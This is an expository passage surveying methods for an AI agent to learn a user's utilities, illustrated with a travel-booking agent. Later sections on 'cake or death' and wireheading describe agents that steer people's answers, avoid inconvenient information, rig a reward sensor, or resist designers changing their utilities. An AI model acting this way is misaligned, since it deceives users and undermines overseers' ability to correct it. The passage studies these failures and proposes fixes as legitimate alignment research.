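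Chen and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the true curve, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With a slope limit of 10, the proof guarantees an error below 0.1 everywhere only after about 4,400 questions. The method progressed much faster in simulations. Over 50 questions, it narrowed the set of possible curves faster than three alternatives, including random utility split.

They also simulated an automated investment adviser that asked one question every four weeks and divided the user's money among five funds and cash. They compared its weekly returns with those of the best portfolio under the user's true utility function. These are the typical differences, calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

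| Questions answered | Maximum utility split | Random utility split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 22 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 44 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Eleven well-chosen questions were more useful than 44 random ones. However, the simulated user never made a mistake, and in this method a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true utility function. Real users do make mistakes, as Ha and colleagues' students did when they gave inconsistent answers.

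The method is also meant to learn the whole curve, whereas Braziunas and Boutilier ask only about utilities that could change the recommendation. If every available trip would arrive within an hour of schedule, the traveller's utility for a 110-minute delay can't affect the recommendation, but maximum utility split might still include a question about it. The answer would be useful if longer delays became possible later.

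Both of the 2026 methods assume a limit on how steeply utility can change, so neither can represent the traveller's sudden loss at ten minutes. A designer could still divide the outcomes into categories by hand and then use either method within the "late" category.

### Values without a common scale

So far we have assumed that the user has a utility for every outcome and that enough questions will reveal it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this may be false. Some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. A person's preferences can also be *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes, the person neither prefers one nor considers the two equally good.

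Suppose a traveller has a job interview and their daughter's concert on the same day, may have to miss one, and cannot say which would be worse to miss. If they were indifferent, a $20 discount on the trip that reaches the concert would be enough to make them choose it. If the discount makes no difference, the two outcomes are not equal in value to them, and no pair of utilities can represent their attitude.

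A designer could easily overlook this by using three categories: "reached both", "missed one" and "missed both". The traveller might find it easy to value "missed one" at 0.6, and the agent would then treat the interview and the concert as interchangeable. If one trip was certain to reach only the interview, and another was certain to reach the concert and had a 1% chance of also reaching the interview, the agent would book the second. The traveller would probably want to make that choice themselves. The designer couldn't detect the problem from the regret bound either, because "missed one" has no category range if its states have no utilities on a common scale.

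Separating the two outcomes would reveal the problem, but yes-or-no questions about gambles could hide it again. Suppose "late" now means missing the concert and "not arrived" means missing both events. The traveller would choose being late over a lottery with a 60% chance of arriving on time, and would choose the lottery if the chance were 90%, but has no preference for chances between those two. If the agent insists on an answer, the traveller may pick one arbitrarily. A method that halves the range after every answer would then produce a precise but nearly meaningless number.

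The agent could keep the whole range instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities that are intervals, or that have several components, among the ways to represent incomplete preferences. If $v$ can be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the flight is better than the train by 0.05 at 0.6 and worse by 0.025 at 0.9, so the agent should let the traveller choose. If the range were 0.4 to 0.7, the flight would be better throughout and the agent could book it. The calculation is the same as in minimax-regret elicitation, but there the range reflects questions that haven't been asked yet, whereas here further questions would not narrow it.

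A defender of numerical utilities can reply that a booking agent does not need a scale for everything its user values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that learning a single reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. A commuter, for example, may be happy to decide how much a half-hour delay matters compared with a higher fare. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so the number the commuter gives may be partly a decision made for this task. Reusing it in an agent that also arranged the commuter's medical appointments would be risky.

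A few categories can make such decisions easier, because the user has to settle only the trade-offs that the task requires. But merging outcomes that the user can't rank hides the difficulty. Before merging two outcomes, the designer can offer the user a small discount on one of them. If the user then chooses the discounted outcome, the two are close enough in value to share a category. If the user still can't choose, the designer should keep them separate and have the agent ask the user whenever a choice depends on them.

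## Learning utilities from choices and feedback

A traveller who can't say how bad it is to arrive late still books trips, and an agent can try to work out the utilities from those bookings. To do this, it needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how someone with given utilities would behave. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each utility function $u$:

$$P(u \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(u)\, P(\text{choices} \mid u).$$

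The last factor is the choice model, the agent's assumptions about the person who made the bookings. Under different assumptions, the same bookings can support different conclusions.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers utilities that would explain a person's recorded behaviour. Some methods assume that the person always acts optimally, while others assume that the person acts nearly optimally or chooses better actions more often than worse ones (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*).

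Set the utility of "on time" to 1 and "not arrived" to 0 again, and let $v$ be the unknown utility of "late". The expected utility of the flight from earlier exceeds that of the train by $0.20 - 0.25v$. If the traveller always chooses the better trip, booking the flight implies that $v$ is at most 0.8. Suppose instead that the traveller sometimes makes mistakes and books the flight with probability $\sigma(10 \times (0.20 - 0.25v))$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the earlier model of pooled comparisons. Someone with $v = 0$ would then book it 88% of the time, and someone with $v = 1$ would book it 38% of the time. Observing the booking therefore multiplies the odds of $v = 0$ against $v = 1$ by about 2.3, but doesn't rule out any value of $v$.

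Either way, the agent also has to know what the traveller believed. Otherwise, a traveller who took the train because they believed a false rumour that the flight had been cancelled would look like one with $v$ above 0.8.

Lazzati and Metelli show how little can be learned from one set of choices, even when the person makes no mistakes and has no false beliefs. In their model, the agent already knows the reward for each step of a task and must learn the person's attitude to risk. This attitude is a utility function over the total reward, with values from 0 to the number of steps in the task. They prove that two utility functions can both fit a person's behaviour perfectly, while a policy that is optimal or very nearly optimal under one loses at least 1 unit of utility under the other.

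For example, booking the flight over the train is consistent with both $v = 0.8$ and $v = 0$. If the agent settles on 0.8, the two trips tie and it might book the train, in which case a traveller with $v = 0$ would lose 0.20 in utility. The agent could avoid this by copying the traveller's bookings without inferring any utilities, but copying doesn't help with choices the traveller has never made. An agent using 0.8 would book a coach that is certain to be late over a flight with an even chance of arriving on time or not at all, and a traveller with $v = 0$ would lose 0.50.

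Choices in more varied situations narrow the range of possible utilities. If the traveller took the coach in that second choice, $v$ would have to lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Each booking works like a standard gamble, except that nobody chose the odds. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a person's optimal policies in every possible environment of a given size (at least three situations, two actions and two steps) would identify the utility function exactly, but no real traveller provides that much data.

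They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten would act differently in the same situation depending on how much they had already earned. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people's choices depend only on their current situation, so these methods would infer these ten people's preferences incorrectly.

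### Learning from comparisons

An agent can also show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. It infers a reward for each step from many such answers, usually by assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in the clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people often don't judge clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within a clip. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

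Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to a clip's regret, the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available. The two models of choice are

$$P(\text{prefer clip 1}) = \sigma(\text{return}_1 - \text{return}_2)$$

and

$$P(\text{prefer clip 1}) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

The difference between judging results and judging decisions matters most when luck is involved. Suppose one traveller books a reckless connection and happens to make it, while another books a sensible one and arrives slightly late. The first traveller got the better result, but the second made the better decision.

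Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model always identifies which policies are best, while partial return can fail to. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. People who reliably prefer better results will rank the prize first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. The booking agent has the same problem, since it learns nothing about $v$ from a traveller ranking "on time" above "late" and "late" above "not arrived". It would learn about $v$ by asking which *booking* was the better decision.

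Under the partial return model, people's mistakes can reveal how far apart two results are in value, if people choose the worse result more often when the values are close. But mistakes can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because it changes the returns of equally long clips by the same amount and leaves the comparisons the same. This constant can change the best policy. If a van loses 1 for every step until it reaches its destination, adding 2 to each step makes it gain 1 per step instead, so its best policy is to drive around forever.

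To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to control a delivery van on a grid of roads and told them how much money each event would earn or cost. They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Choice model | Prediction loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

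The last column converts the losses into geometric averages. The regret model does better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. When the researchers learned rewards from sets of about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced it.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. These participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, but a traveller might rate an excellent route poorly just because they had never heard of the station where they would change trains.

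### Training people to fit the model

If people don't answer the way the choice model assumes, a designer can change the model or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same delivery task. They kept the rewards the same and tried to influence how people used them to compare clips.

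They compared each intervention with a control group. The experiment in which people saw each clip's partial return or regret had about 40 people per group, and the others had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Train people to use the model | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
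| Train people, then switch to a new task | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | No clear change |
| Reword the question | Yes ($p < 0.05$) | Slightly, not significant |

The first intervention works only if the designer already knows the true rewards, so it has no practical use. The last is the easiest to carry out because it changes only the question's wording. The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making", instead of "Which path do you prefer?" They also tested new wordings in a version of the task with random events. One was meant to make people consider both the rewards in a clip and the position at its end, but it moved their answers significantly towards the regret model instead.

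Most of the interventions also led to better learned rewards. The main exception was training people to use partial return in the same task. Their answers fitted the model much better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from them were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification failures described above, but they overlook it when they conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards. The result matters to a designer because it means people can follow a choice model faithfully and still reveal less than they would have without training.

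### Deciding when to ask

An agent can act while it is learning the user's utilities. It can keep a probability distribution over utility functions, choose the action with the highest expected utility under that distribution, and ask a question whenever the answer is worth the interruption.

Suppose the agent thinks a new traveller is equally likely to value "late" at 0.65 or 0.85 on the original scale. If it can't ask, it only needs the average, 0.75. The flight is then worth 0.8725 and the train 0.8625, so it books the flight. If it asks first, it books the flight when the answer is 0.65 and the train when the answer is 0.85, for an average utility of $0.5 \times 0.8475 + 0.5 \times 0.9125 = 0.88$. Asking therefore gains 0.0075 for one trip, which may not justify bothering the traveller, but the same answer gains 0.75 over 100 similar trips.

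*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies this trade-off when the agent is also learning how the world works. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option leads to one of two outcomes with an unknown probability, and the person's preference between the outcomes is also unknown. The agent sees the outcomes but never sees how much the person values them. It can ask about an option instead of trying one, but each question subtracts 1 from its total reward, which is the most any option can add, and the answers are noisy.

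Three common strategies do badly here, with total regret that grows in proportion to time. *Thompson sampling* chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking a question is never the best action in itself, because it reduces the agent's reward by 1 and every option gives at least 0. The agent therefore never asks, and picks options at random forever. An agent that asks on a fixed schedule keeps losing reward on questions whose answers it no longer needs. One that explores for a set period and then stops always has some chance of settling on the wrong option and never discovering the mistake.

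*Information-directed sampling* instead chooses the mixture of actions that minimises

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gained}}.$$

To see what this does, suppose the best-looking option has an expected regret of $\Delta_1$ and teaches the agent nothing, while a question has a larger regret of $\Delta_2$ and gives $I$ units of information. If the agent asks with probability $q$, the ratio is

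$$\frac{\bigl[(1-q)\Delta_1 + q\Delta_2\bigr]^2}{qI}.$$

When $\Delta_2$ is at least twice $\Delta_1$, this is smallest at $q = \Delta_1/(\Delta_2 - \Delta_1)$. With regrets of 0.06 and 1.56, the agent asks 4% of the time. Once it has learned enough to reduce them to 0.015 and 1.515, it asks 1% of the time. The agent asks less often as it becomes more confident, but it keeps asking occasionally as long as any doubt remains.

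Jeon and Van Roy prove that the total regret of this method grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 16 options, total regret grew more slowly, at about the square root of $T$. Agents that explored for the first 3,200 or 16,000 steps often still failed to find the best option.

### Cake or death

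The agent in the last example gains by asking because its goal is to satisfy the person's actual preferences. If its designer specifies that goal slightly wrong, the agent can gain by avoiding the truth or by influencing what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, attributes this to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones.

The usual illustration is "cake or death". In the version in *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, an agent has two equally likely utility functions. One gives it 1 for every cake it bakes, and the other 1 for every death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right.

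If the agent doesn't ask, baking the cake has an expected utility of 0.5 and causing the three deaths has an expected utility of 1.5. If it asks, it will bake the cake half the time and cause the deaths half the time. An agent that judges these results by its *current* beliefs gives asking an expected utility of 1, which is less than 1.5, so it causes the deaths without asking.

The mistake is to undervalue a cake that the agent would bake only after learning that cakes are good. *Cake, or death!* gives a formula that avoids it, in which the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

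$$\sum_w p(w \mid e, a) \sum_u u(w)\, p(C(u) \mid w).$$

Here $w$ is a possible world, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function. The agent now judges each result by the beliefs that would be justified in the world where that result happens. Asking is worth $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$ to the agent, so it asks.

But the agent can influence the evidence those beliefs depend on. If a person's answer settles which function is correct, an agent that could make the person say "death" would score 3.

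An agent that scores itself by its later beliefs may also avoid facts that would make its job harder. Suppose the agent can bake one cake or cause one death, and thinks each is equally likely to be the moral task. One task always succeeds and the other succeeds only 10% of the time. Someone offers to tell the agent that the moral task is the hard one. If the agent declines and later finds that baking is hard, it causes a death and expects to score 0.5. If it accepts and then finds that baking is hard, it knows that cakes are good and expects only 0.1, so it prefers to decline.

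Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example of a chess program that learns from a reward signal whether it is supposed to win. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. Losing is therefore worth −1/3 on average, and a neutral position is worth 0 either way, so the program should avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and rigs its reward sensor to report 1, it treats the report as proof that losing is good, and scores 1. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents learning from demonstrations or advice can manipulate their evidence in the same way.

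The booking agent could do this without tampering with a sensor. Suppose travellers are equally likely to value "late" at 0.65 or 0.85, but all of them say 0.85 if the agent asks while they are on holiday. With honest answers, the agent would score 0.88 on average. If it asks during their holiday, it can book the train for everyone and score 0.9125, although the train is worth only 0.8625 to them on average.

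### Proposed fixes

Everitt and Hutter's solution forbids actions that would bias the evidence. The agent may take an action only if the probability it assigns to observing each reward afterwards matches the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. In the chess example, those beliefs imply a two-thirds chance of observing −1 after a loss. Rigging the sensor would guarantee an observed reward of 1, so the rule forbids it.

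The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. In a small simulation, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always rigged its sensor, while the restricted agent kept to the permitted actions. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designer still has to supply beliefs about utilities that match the agent's predictions when its sensors work properly.

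Armstrong proposes an "indifferent" agent, which has no motive to manipulate the learning process. Holtman's compensation for changes in utility, described earlier, also aims to make the agent indifferent.

*Maximal lotteries for value learning* replaces expected utility. The agent imagines competing against another agent in an identical world, and tries to maximise its chance of producing the result the user likes better. Free information about the user can only help it win, so it has no reason to avoid learning. It judges results by the user's initial utilities, so it gains nothing by changing the user's tastes.

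Choosing whichever option is more likely to be better can sacrifice a lot of expected utility, because it ignores how much better that option is. Suppose a robot knows that Ann likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges, but not which. It can buy ten apples or a basket with one of each fruit. The basket is better two times out of three, so the robot buys it. But if Ann's utility is the number of pieces she likes, the basket is worth 1 and the apples are worth 3.3 on average. Under the same rule, the robot would choose a 60% chance of $101 over a certain $100.

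Another approach, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, treats the person and the agent as partners in a game. Both benefit when the agent satisfies the person's utility function, which only the person knows. According to *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, this also removes the incentive problem, but only by assuming that the person plays perfectly and sees through any manipulation. Jeon and Van Roy object that the approach also assumes both partners fully understand the environment.

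A commenter on the maximal-lottery proposal points out that it doesn't say how the agent would know which human actions are evidence for which utility functions. This problem affects all these methods. If the designer doesn't supply a rule for interpreting actions, the agent may learn one that works in training but leads it to misread people later. This rule is again the choice model, and the agent needs it to interpret evidence correctly even when it has no incentive to manipulate that evidence.

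### Fixed categories with learned values

Fixed coarse utilities avoid motivated value selection because the agent has nothing to learn about values. The utility of "late" stays at 0.65 whatever the traveller says, so the agent gains nothing by choosing when to ask. But if its utilities depend on the categories a classifier reports, it could still gain by fooling the classifier.

But it never corrects the designer's mistakes. It will keep booking the flight for a traveller who values "late" at 0.85, and it may resist if the designer tries to change the number it uses.

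A hybrid keeps the categories fixed and lets the agent learn their values. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_k P(C_k \mid \pi)\, E[c_k \mid \text{data}],$$

where the data can be answers, comparisons or past bookings. Jeon and Van Roy's model has much the same structure, with a fixed list of observable outcomes and unknown preferences over them. With three categories, the agent has only one number to learn, so each choice says much more about it than it would about a utility function over every state. The agent can also start from the values that other travellers gave, as Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program did.

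If every learned value is within $\ell$ of its category's midpoint, regret is at most $2(e + \ell)$, by the same argument as for grouped users. But values learned from bookings reflect past delays rather than category midpoints, so the agent can still overvalue the coach that always arrives two hours late.

But choices can show the agent that a category is too broad. Suppose the traveller prefers a guaranteed 15-minute delay to a flight with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of not arriving, but prefers that flight to a guaranteed 115-minute delay. The flight has a utility of 0.6975. Both delays count as "late", so "late" would need a utility both above and below that. One conflict might be a slip, but if such conflicts keep happening, the agent should ask the designer to split the category.

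Learning brings back the incentive to steer, but the designer can limit the damage by restricting each value to a plausible range. If "late" must stay between 0.50 and 0.80, and the right value is in that range, the learned value can't be wrong by more than 0.30. As with the traveller who valued "late" at 0.85, the error's effect on a choice between two plans is proportional to the difference in their chances of arriving late. For the flight and the train, choosing the wrong plan because of this error lowers expected utility by at most $0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.075$, not counting error within categories. The designer could also fix the wording and timing of the questions in advance, so that the agent can't save them for when travellers are on holiday.

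### Comparing the methods

The guarantees below for coarse categories assume that the designer knows how much utility varies within each category. Those for the other methods assume that users answer accurately or behave as the choice model predicts.

| | Coarse categories | Direct questioning | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human effort** | The designer chooses the categories and a few numbers; users need do nothing | A few questions if they target the decision, hundreds or more for a full utility function | Many quick judgments | Little, if the agent can observe ordinary behaviour |
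| **Guarantee** | Regret of at most $2e$ if every reachable state is within $e$ of its coarse utility | A limit on worst-case regret if the answers are accurate and the form of the utility function is right | Identifies the best policies with unlimited data under the regret model, but not always under partial return | Narrows the possible utilities; exact only with choices from every possible environment |
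| **New situations** | The bound holds until a new state falls outside its category's expected range | Works for outcomes the questions covered; others need new questions | Depends on whether the learned rewards still apply | Utilities that fit the same past choices can recommend opposite actions |
| **Diverse users** | Needs separate values, and sometimes finer categories | Each user can answer separately, or answer a few questions to join a group | Pooling can hide strong minority preferences; separate models need more data | Needs a separate record for each user, or a way to group similar ones |
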